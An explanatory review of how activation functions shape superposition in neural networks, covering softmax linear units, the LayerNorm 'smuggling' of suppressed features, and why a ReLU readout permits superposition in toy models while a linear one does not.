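# How the choice of activation function shapes superposition in toy models

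## Background: features, neurons and the places where a nonlinearity can act

Superposition means that a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve. An activation function is the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between its linear maps, usually to one number at a time. Since 2022 researchers have studied how the choice of activation function affects the amount and form of superposition, mostly in toy models, which are networks small enough to read weight by weight and trained on synthetic data. The experimenter chooses a toy model's features in advance, and so can check directly which of them the network has stored and where. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so whether toy-model findings hold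 there is a separate question.

### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network alternates between a linear step, which multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights and usually adds a learned constant called the bias, and an activation function. Without the activation function, many layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a product of matrices is just another matrix. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls each output coordinate of the linear step a neuron, and its value on a given input the neuron's activation. A layer with m neurons has an m-dimensional activation space, and each input corresponds to one point in that space.

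The wish for neurons that mean one thing comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into something like readable programs. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. Understanding a weight requires knowing what the activations at its two ends stand for, just as understanding a line of code requires knowing what its variables stand for. They also argue that the volume of activation space grows exponentially with its dimension, so nobody can study it region by region, whereas decomposing it into N features that can each be understood separately leaves N things to understand. If every neuron carried one feature, the architecture would provide that decomposition without further work.

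Some neurons come close to this, such as curve detectors in vision models. Many others respond to several apparently unrelated things. One, for example, responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A monosemantic, or dedicated, neuron represents a single feature.

What counts as a feature in a real network is unsettled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three working definitions and decline to commit themselves. Toy models avoid the difficulty: a feature is one coordinate xᵢ of a synthetic input vector x with n coordinates. The network stores x as a shorter vector

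h = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

where W has m rows and n columns. The column wᵢ is the feature direction of feature i, and the value xᵢ sets how far h moves along it. Word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words, are the familiar case: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". That trained networks represent concepts in this additive way is called the linear representation hypothesis. A toy model satisfies it by construction, a trained one at best approximately.

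### Overlap, interference and sparsity

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Superposition relies on this. The drawback appears even in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider a two-dimensional layer that must store amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1. They put red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). These directions are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has inner product −1/2.

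To read a feature back, take the inner product of h with that feature's direction:

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ.

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, the false signal that other active features cause because their directions overlap with wᵢ. When only red is active, at full strength, h = (1, 0). The readout is then 1 for red, which is correct, and −1/2 for green and for blue, which are absent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) write the general reconstruction by adding a bias to this expression and applying an activation function, which may be the identity, to the result. Much of the later argument is about how different activation functions affect the interference.

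Interference can also destroy information. A salmon colour with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) and a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) are both stored at the point (1/3, 0), so no readout can tell them apart. If at most two of the three primaries are ever active at once, each stored point comes from only one colour. This restriction excludes salmon and white, which need all three primaries.

This is why sparsity matters. In the standard synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is active with probability p and zero otherwise, and active features take values uniformly between 0 and 1. With a hundred features and p = 0.01, one feature is active on average, and two particular features are both active on one input in ten thousand. In this setup, lower p means higher sparsity. Compressed sensing, which studies how to recover mostly-zero vectors from few measurements, uses "sparsity" for the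 number of nonzero entries, so a sparser vector has a lower sparsity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues follow that convention.

Features also differ in how much they matter. The importance Iᵢ is the weight that the error on feature i carries in the training loss,

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over the inputs,

where x′ᵢ is the network's reconstruction. One of the first experiments sets Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ for twenty features, which makes the first count nearly nine hundred times as much as the twentieth. A network short of dimensions can then ignore a feature, share a dimension among several, or give one a dimension to itself. The fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies goes by the name of capacity.

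Definitions of superposition vary a little. For Elhage and colleagues it means simply more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues set two conditions on a set of features: each direction must have a nonzero inner product with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a tolerance ε. They measure recovery by

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²] / Var[xᵢ],

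which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Two overlapping features in a very wide layer could meet these conditions and fail the simpler test. The cases of most interest, with n well above m and the features still legible, pass both.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can each respond to several features without the layer being in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two features in a layer of two neurons, with the first stored along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). The neurons' activations are then 0.71 and 0.71 when only the first feature is active at strength 1, and −0.71 and 0.71 when only the second is. Both neurons now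 respond to both features and would look polysemantic if examined singly, but the layer still stores only two features in two dimensions.

The two feature directions are still orthogonal, since the inner product of w₁ and w₂ is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. There are two features in two dimensions, and the inner product of h with w₁ is exactly x₁. Rotation changes what each neuron responds to but preserves every inner product between feature directions, so polysemanticity, unlike interference, depends on the choice of axes.

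A neuron can also respond to several inputs because of the computation its layer performs. For example, a layer can multiply two inputs a and b through the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, using neurons that respond to a + b and to a − b. Each of these neurons responds to both inputs, even if the layer has enough neurons to give each input its own.

Superposition does imply polysemanticity, because when there are more features than neurons, the features cannot all have neurons of their own. In the earlier of their two 2022 papers, Elhage and colleagues therefore use "polysemanticity" for the observation about neurons and "superposition" for one hypothesis that would explain it.

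### The privileged basis

The rotation did not change the network's output because everything around the two neurons was linear. If O is any rotation matrix, then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so a network that encodes with OW and decodes with its transpose behaves exactly like one that uses W. The individual coordinates of h therefore have no special meaning, and researchers call this having no privileged basis.

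Applying an activation function to the two neurons removes this freedom. The ReLU, max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves the unrotated code unchanged, since the feature values are never negative. In the rotated code, the second feature alone gives (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). Reading along the two directions now gives 1/2 for both features, even though the first is absent. The axes along which the function acts are now special, and training with this function can favor features that line up with them. A coordinate system that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for its directions.

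Features may not align with neurons even when alignment has a benefit. If features are sparse enough, the gain from representing more of them can outweigh that benefit.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the fully connected or MLP layers have a privileged basis because they apply an activation function to each coordinate. Word embeddings don't have one, and in theory neither does the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. In practice, however, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual coordinates of the residual stream do become special. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update of each coordinate separately.

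In ordinary networks, the special directions are the neuron axes because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, but other functions can have different special directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses activation functions whose special directions the experimenter can rotate or change in number, which separates the effect of the function from any effect of the axes themselves.

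### Six elementwise functions

An elementwise function acts on each neuron separately. The table lists the six such functions that recur in this literature, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The third column shows each function's output for −1/2, the false signal for green in the colour example, and the fourth shows its output for a true signal of 1.

| Function | Formula | At −1/2 | At 1 | Shape |
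|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (identity) | z | −0.50 | 1.00 | A straight line |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 1.00 | Flat at zero for negative inputs, then a straight line, with a corner between |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.15 | 0.84 | A ReLU with its corner rounded; dips to about −0.17 below zero |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.19 | 0.73 | Like GELU, with a gentler bend and a deeper dip, to about −0.28 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.46 | 0.76 | An S-curve from −1 to 1 through the origin |
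| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.38 | 0.73 | An S-curve from 0 to 1, with the value 1/2 at zero |

GELU and SiLU are closely related to ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, start from a random switch that keeps the input z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. GELU is the average outcome, zΦ(z), so it weights an input by its size, whereas ReLU keeps or zeroes an input based only on its sign. SiLU is the Swish function z / (1 + e^(−βz)) with β = 1. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) points out that Swish approaches ReLU as β grows.

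GELU and SiLU are negative for every negative input, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves for GELU, and they approach zero from below without reaching it as the input becomes very negative. ReLU sets small negative inputs to zero, whereas GELU and SiLU give small negative outputs. GELU and SiLU also curve where ReLU is linear. Close to zero, GELU(z) is roughly z/2 + 0.4z², and the quadratic term lets a neuron form products of its inputs.

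The table leaves out the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies z by softmax(z), because each of its outputs depends on all the neurons at once.

### Where the nonlinearity sits

Two experiments can both use ReLU but for different purposes, and later disagreements often depend on this difference. The ReLU can act in three places.

The nonlinearity can act in the readout alone. The network stores the features linearly, h = Wx, and applies the activation function only when it reconstructs them, x′ = f(Wᵀh + b). The stored vector has no privileged basis, so the analysis should examine the feature directions and their inner products. This setup resembles a word embedding or a residual stream, with f standing in for the next layer that uses the features. Elhage and colleagues justify it by arguing that a real network that computes with a feature will eventually pass it through an activation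 function.

The nonlinearity can also act in the hidden layer, h = f(Wx), where it applies to the compressed values. The coordinates of h are then neurons in the strict sense, so we can ask whether a feature has a neuron to itself. This hidden layer corresponds to an MLP layer. Many such models also have an activation function in the readout, and if an experiment changes both functions at once, we cannot tell which one caused the effect.

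Finally, the nonlinearity can come from multiplication within the layer. A gated layer computes f(Ax) ⊙ (Bx), where A and B are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) defines several versions, including SwiGLU, in which f is Swish, and the bilinear layer, which omits f. Unlike a ReLU neuron, whose output is never negative, a SwiGLU neuron can output a large value of either sign, because multiplying Bx by f(Ax) preserves the sign of Bx wherever f(Ax) is positive.

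The task a toy model performs matters as much as where its nonlinearity acts. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) observe that earlier theory treated superposition as a way to pass information through a bottleneck, and they distinguish this from computing on the features.

A storage model compresses n features into m < n dimensions and must then reconstruct the original n values. In the standard version, the matrix W writes the features into the smaller space and its transpose Wᵀ reads them out, so each feature uses the same direction for both.

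A computation model must output a nonlinear function of its features, so the hidden activation function must compute something that a linear map cannot. For this function, Elhage and colleagues use the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons per feature compute exactly as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Hänni and colleagues use the logical AND of every pair of features.

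## June 2022: softmax linear units are tried in language models

Researchers first tried to reduce superposition by changing the activation function in full-size language models, three months before the first toy models of superposition came out. In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published results on the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function they had designed to push features onto their own neurons. They trained transformers with up to 50 billion parameters using SoLU and tested whether people found the neurons easier to understand.

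### What the function does to a vector

SoLU starts from GELU, which is close to z·sigmoid(1.7z). The sigmoid there turns a single number into a weight between 0 and 1. Softmax does the same for a whole vector at once: it gives neuron i the weight e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), so that the weights of all the neurons in the layer add up to 1. Putting softmax in the sigmoid's place gives

SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z), multiplied entry by entry.

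Three small vectors show the effect.

| Input z | Softmax weights | SoLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first vector, the large values are four times the small ones before the activation and eighty times after it. The second vector is what a feature with its own neuron produces, and it keeps about 95% of its size. The third is what a feature spread over all four neurons produces, and it shrinks to a quarter of its size. The third vector, (1, 1, 1, 1), is shorter than the second, (4, 0, 0, 0), but a spread-out vector of equal length also shrinks more. (2, 2, 2, 2) comes out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1, while the output for (4, 0, 0, 0) has length 3.79. A ReLU would leave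 both unchanged.

In a real layer the suppression is much stronger, because every neuron adds to the softmax denominator. Among 3,072 neurons, a single value of 4 with zeros everywhere else gets a weight below 2% and becomes 0.07. It must reach about 8 to keep half its size.

Elhage and colleagues had several reasons to think this would help. SoLU produces lateral inhibition, a neuroscience term for active units damping their neighbours. It also makes activations roughly sparse, and it is superlinear, meaning that a neuron's output grows faster than in proportion to its input. These properties all penalize features spread across many neurons. Ordinary activation functions already encourage features to line up with neurons, and SoLU was meant to strengthen that effect.

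The superposition hypothesis implied that if a network performs better because its features share neurons, an activation function that stops the sharing should make it perform worse. Elhage and colleagues tried softmax linear units anyway, because they suspected that avoiding superposition during training would be easier than untangling it afterwards.

### The cost in performance, and the extra LayerNorm

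In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but a model with SoLU and no other change performed like a model 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. The comparison uses scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size. A one-billion-parameter model that reaches the loss expected of a two-billion-parameter baseline is rated 2×, and a model that does worse than a baseline of its own size is rated below 1×.

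Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. They hoped it would fix the size of the activations and so make training easier, and it recovered nearly all of the lost performance. They trained models with one to 64 layers, or roughly 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and every SoLU model performed like a baseline between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. For the largest model, the figure was 1.01. The training loss, measured in nats, usually differed from the baseline's by no more than about 0.01, out of a total between 1.6 and 3.

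Seven downstream tests, including reading, general knowledge and arithmetic, showed no overall trend. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. The baseline had an advantage because its settings were carried over from earlier work, while nobody had tuned any for SoLU. Computing the softmax slowed training by less than 1%.

Most of the published experiments therefore used LN(SoLU(z)). However, people judged the pre-LayerNorm activations, which the rest of the network never receives directly.

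### The blinded study

Three of the paper's authors judged the neurons. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly, with the firing tokens (words or pieces of words) shaded by strength. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. At each of five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), they judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline, in random order and without knowing which model each came from.

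At the four model sizes from 1 to 40 layers, Elhage and colleagues marked about 35% of the baseline neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. That is roughly 21 neurons against 36 at each size, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that recurs at all four. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, or about 20 neurons against 25, and sampling error alone could easily produce a difference that small. It is fairer to call this no clear gain, although Elhage and colleagues counted it as a reduced but real one.

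The researchers didn't know why the largest model benefited less. Its neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, so a minute or two may have been too short for evaluators to recognise them. Something about training very deep models may also have weakened the effect. A SoLU model with 12 billion parameters still showed a strong gain, so the change came somewhere between 12 and 50 billion.

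"Softmax Linear Units" also tests a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, to separate the effects of the two changes. Its neurons scored about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the LayerNorm, though 60 neurons are too few to tell how much.

The judges disagreed on the size of the effect. Two found about 40% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the third found about 20% and 60%. When they discussed their ratings after the unblinding, the third judge seemed to have held neurons to a higher standard and been less willing to overlook weak firings. In *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary of the paper, a reader asked for a repeat with a larger sample.

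The snippets also showed where a neuron fired but, except by accident, not where it should have fired and didn't. A neuron that looks like a detector for some pattern may therefore respond to only part of it.

Some neurons also passed a stricter test, in which their effect on the prediction had to match the inputs that activated them. If LayerNorm is ignored, an MLP neuron in a one-layer model affects the prediction only through a linear path, so its output weights show which next tokens it makes more likely. One neuron in the one-layer SoLU model fired on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, as expected of a base64 neuron.

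In larger models, Elhage and colleagues found neurons in early layers for the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and a neuron in the last layer that fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers". They had made almost no progress in interpreting the first MLP layer of any earlier model. They explored the larger models informally and did not do a matching search of the baseline models.

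### How suppressed features return

The extra LayerNorm undoes part of what SoLU does, and a short derivation shows which part. Let S = Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) be the softmax denominator. It is a single positive number, the same for every neuron in the layer, so SoLU(z) = (z · e^z) / S. Now multiply any vector by a positive constant α. Its mean and its standard deviation both grow by the factor α, and when LayerNorm subtracts the one and divides by the other, α cancels. With α = 1/S this gives

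LN(SoLU(z)) = LN((z · e^z) / S) = LN(z · e^z).

The softmax denominator has no effect on anything after the LayerNorm. A network trained with the elementwise function z · e^z instead of SoLU would be identical except in the intermediate activations that the judges looked at.

Suppose that in a layer of four neurons, feature A activates only the first neuron, giving (4, 0, 0, 0), while feature B is spread across the second and third, giving (0, 1, 1, 0). After SoLU these become (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0), so B has about a seventh of A's length and would be easy to miss. LayerNorm then turns them into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and (−1, 1, 1, −1), which both have length 2, so B reaches the next layer at the same overall strength as A.

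When both features are active, the input is (4, 1, 1, 0) and the result is about (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60). The neurons carrying B differ from the inactive fourth neuron by only 0.03, compared with 2 when only B is active. B is therefore detectable only when A is inactive. This loses little when features are sparse, because A and B rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues proposed that trained SoLU models contain two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever any are present, and the other features have a large effect only when none are. They described the second tier as superposition that passes through the LayerNorm in small activations.

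To look for it, they collected text examples at every level of a neuron's activation, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, the examples after the LayerNorm included many more that didn't fit the interpretation, especially where the neuron was only slightly active. One author took a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mostly as adjectives for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm, again at low activations. He knew while sorting which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, and he tested only one neuron, but the effect was large enough to convince the team.

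Performance dropped when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm let them through again. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis over its rivals. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because they had added the LayerNorm to make training easier, and that may also have contributed to the recovery. The loss curves are consistent with both explanations.

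### Doubts about judging neurons by their strongest firings

The judges in the blinded study saw only each neuron's strongest activations, before the LayerNorm. SoLU enlarges strong activations relative to weak ones, and the later check found the unrelated features among the weak ones. The judges therefore saw the part of each neuron's activity that SoLU makes easier to interpret.

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. Top examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped that such neurons would also have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, particularly for models designed so that large activations have a single meaning. They concluded that the measure is probably not a good guide for experiments on architecture. The figures of 35% and 60% still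 describe the share of neurons with a recognisable meaning when they fire strongly, which is a weaker finding than the study aimed for.

The original paper had already warned that looking only at the SoLU activations could give the false impression of understanding every feature. A commenter on the forum summary went further, suggesting that methods for making models interpretable might select for networks that look simple while the real computation happens elsewhere. The SoLU results don't require such a pessimistic reading, but the second tier of features is a mild example of the problem.

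In October 2023, much the same Anthropic group published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that SoLU may make some neurons more interpretable while making others less so. They gave up trying to build fully monosemantic language models through architecture, partly because they had come to think that models reach a lower training loss when features share neurons. Instead, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract features from an ordinary model's activations.

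### Later experiments on SoLU models

Most later work on SoLU used much smaller models than the original study did. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, released twelve toy language models, which *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* lists. They are ordinary language models scaled down to between one and four layers, some with GELU, some with SoLU and some with no MLP layers. Other researchers could therefore compare GELU and SoLU with little compute, but only at sizes where the original study had found that SoLU worked best.

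Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared SoLU and GELU by model stitching. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small linear layer and trained only that layer. If the first model's representation contains what the second needs, the combined model should still predict text well. They used Nanda's three-layer and four-layer models, with 9.4 and 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's representation into a GELU model raised the loss more than the reverse. They conjectured that SoLU reduces the effective capacity of the hidden layers, so a SoLU model holds less useful information than a GELU model with similar overall performance.

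This fits the idea that SoLU limits how many features a layer can carry, but the control runs allow another explanation. Stitching a SoLU model to itself worked better than stitching a GELU model to itself, so SoLU models may be easier to attach things to. That would lower the loss of the GELU-into-SoLU combination regardless of what the GELU representation contained. Brown and colleagues replied that both mixed combinations did worse than GELU with GELU, so the difficulty of training the joining layer can't fully explain the results. This shows that the two kinds of model differ but doesn't establish why one direction is worse. They also cautioned that the result might not carry over to much larger models.

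Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tested for smuggling more directly in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* and found no evidence of it. They searched a one-layer SoLU model for neurons that were weakly active before the LayerNorm but mattered a great deal to the prediction. When they removed the weakest 10% of activations after the LayerNorm and measured the change in loss, they found no distinct group of small but important activations. They also looked at tokens where the layer as a whole mattered but no single neuron stood out, and found that the LayerNorm did not enlarge activations more on these tokens than on random ones.

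They wrote the paper quickly at a hackathon, warned that nobody had carefully checked the results, and left the question open. Their first search was also poorly suited to its target, because a feature spread thinly over many neurons needn't give any one of them a large effect.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, studied the neurons of a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer. They chose SoLU because they expected more of its neurons to have a single meaning. Their program took ten of the text examples that activated a neuron most strongly, cut unnecessary context, tried substitutes for the important words, and combined the results into a graph that could predict when the neuron would fire on ten further examples.

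The average F1 score, which combines the share of the graph's predicted firings that were correct with the share of actual firings it predicted, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. Foote and colleagues attributed the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract concepts in longer contexts. Elhage and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for their 64-layer model. One SoLU neuron had three disconnected graphs, for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase, so SoLU did not eliminate polysemantic neurons. The experiment also relied on the strongest examples and had no GELU model for comparison, so it can't show how much SoLU helped.

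OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used a different method, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons and then scored them. It reports that training the explained model with a different activation function, which the summary doesn't name, improved the scores. A high score means that the explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, so the caveat about strong firings applies here too.

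SoLU never became a standard choice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU transformers uncommon and counts this as a limitation of methods that depend on them. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* compares SoLU with five other activation functions in a small network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes SoLU as an early attempt to change the architecture, limited mainly by the smuggling of superposition through the LayerNorm. According to the survey, constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, which motivates constraining the whole network. Its example is weight-sparse training, which sets most of a transformer's weights to zero so that each neuron receives input from only a few others. The resulting models have much smaller circuits for particular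 tasks, but they lose performance, as SoLU does without its LayerNorm, and researchers have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

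## September 2022: why a ReLU readout allows superposition and a linear one does not

Three months after the SoLU paper, much the same Anthropic group published *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of networks small enough to examine weight by weight. Elhage and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same synthetic data, identical except that one had a linear readout and the other ended in a ReLU. The ReLU network stored more features than it had dimensions once the features were sparse enough, but the linear network never did.

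### The storage model

Both networks are storage models of the standard kind, with h = Wx and the transpose of W as the readout:

linear readout: x′ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU readout: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Both minimize the importance-weighted squared error on the standard sparse data, in which active features take values between 0 and 1.

The n × n matrix WᵀW shows what a trained network has stored. Its entry in row j and column i is wⱼ·wᵢ, which measures how strongly feature i appears in the readout of feature j. Perfect reconstruction would need the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But WᵀW has rank at most m, while the identity has rank n, so every solution is a compromise between storing all the features and keeping them apart.

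If the network doesn't store a feature, the feature's direction wᵢ is zero and its readout is just the bias bᵢ. The first use of the bias is to supply the best constant guess for such a feature, which is its average value, p/2.

### Why overlap gains nothing with a linear readout

Suppose that the features are independent and all have variance σ². The bias takes care of their averages, so only the variation around the averages matters. The linear readout of feature j then misses by (‖wⱼ‖² − 1) times the variation in feature j, plus wⱼ·wᵢ times the variation in each other feature. Because the features are independent, the squares of these contributions add, which gives

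L = σ² [ Σⱼ Iⱼ (1 − ‖wⱼ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)² ].

Elhage and colleagues call the two sums feature benefit and interference. The first falls as the network stores more features at full length, and the second grows whenever two feature directions overlap, whatever the sign. Sparsity enters only through σ², which multiplies both sums, so making the features rarer doesn't change which weights are best.

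When all features are equally important, a short argument shows how low this loss can go. Write A for WᵀW and λ for its eigenvalues, the factors by which A stretches its principal directions. The loss is then

σ² tr((I − A)²) = σ² (n − Σ (2λ − λ²)).

Each term 2λ − λ² is at most 1, with equality at λ = 1, and A has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. The sum therefore can't exceed m, and the error is at least σ²(n − m). Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) use this argument in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. Shi and colleagues derive the same bound for a linear readout that has its own matrix V instead of sharing the encoder's weights. The bound still holds because VᵀW also has rank at most m, and the closest such matrix to the identity is at a squared Frobenius distance of n − m.

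Giving m features a dimension each and ignoring the others reaches the bound exactly, and so do some overlapping arrangements. For example, the three colour directions from earlier, 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, reach it when shortened so that ‖wᵢ‖² = 2/3. The overlaps are then −1/3, and each feature has an error of σ²(1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = σ²/3, for a total of σ². Storing two colours perfectly and dropping the third gives the same total, and no overlapping arrangement can do better.

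Differences in importance break the tie. The lowest loss then comes from storing only the m most important features, which is what the trained linear networks did. This is a version of principal component analysis, the standard method of keeping the directions that account for most of the variance. With n = 20, m = 5 and Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, the five stored features carry 83% of the total importance.

The bound assumes independent features. Prieto and colleagues show that if correlated features vary within m or fewer dimensions, a linear readout can eliminate interference on inactive features.

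### What the ReLU changes

With a ReLU at the end, the loss no longer splits into two neat sums. Elhage and colleagues instead group the inputs by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + …

Here Lₖ is the loss on inputs with k active features, added up over all the ways of choosing them. When features are sparse, L₀ and L₁ dominate. L₀ covers the empty input and equals Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(bⱼ)², so it only penalizes positive biases. L₁ is the first term in which features can interfere. When the single active feature has the value 1, it is

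L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The feature benefit and interference terms appear again, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. If wⱼ·wᵢ is negative and bⱼ is zero or below, the ReLU outputs zero, the correct value for the inactive feature j. Two features in exactly opposite directions have wⱼ·wᵢ = −1, the largest overlap in magnitude that unit vectors can have. The ReLU outputs 0 for the inactive feature, where a linear readout would output −1.

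Sparsity matters for the ReLU readout but not for the linear one. Storing an extra feature helps only when that feature is active, so the benefit is proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active. In a linear network, a single active feature is enough to cause interference, so the loss from interference is also proportional to p, and making features rarer gives no advantage. With a ReLU and only negative overlaps, interference does harm only when at least two features are active together. The loss then scales as p², so the benefit exceeds it when p is small enough.

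A network that packs many features into few dimensions can't make all the overlaps negative, but a negative bias helps with the positive ones. If the false signal is 0.1 and the bias is −0.1, the ReLU outputs zero. True signals also lose 0.1, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that longer weight vectors can make up for this, because multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies the whole output by α. The correction is perfect for features that are either off or exactly 1, but not for features with graded values, because a weak but real signal can fall below the threshold.

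*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) derives the exact loss for inputs with one active feature of random strength. In its formula, an overlap g > 0 with a bias of −β, where β is at most g, adds an error of (g − β)³/(3g) to the inactive feature. Without a bias the error is g²/3, and a bias of −g/2 removes seven eighths of it.

Five features spaced evenly around a circle (m = 2) illustrate the trade-off. Each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features on the far side. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so the far pair adds no error. With unit vectors and no bias, the error on one feature, summed over the five possible single-feature inputs, is 0.064. A bias of −0.12 lowers this to 0.028, including the error the bias adds when the feature itself is active. With a bias of −0.28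 and directions lengthened to ‖wᵢ‖² = 1.35, it falls to 0.016. Leaving the feature out gives an error of 0.33.

The terms for two or more active features are harder to write down, since several interferences add up and reach the active features too. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solve the model for large n, where the combined interference on any one feature behaves like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. They split the loss on each feature into a part for when it is active and a part for when it isn't:

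L = p·L_on + (1 − p)·L_off.

Most features are off most of the time, so L_off dominates unless the network suppresses it, which a ReLU with a negative bias does. In one trained network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries of the weight matrix were all close to 1.29 and the biases all close to −0.18. These networks had separate encoding and decoding matrices, so the result doesn't depend on sharing weights between the two. As m increased, the loss of the best linear network fell in a straight line, while the loss of the ReLU network dropped steeply at first.

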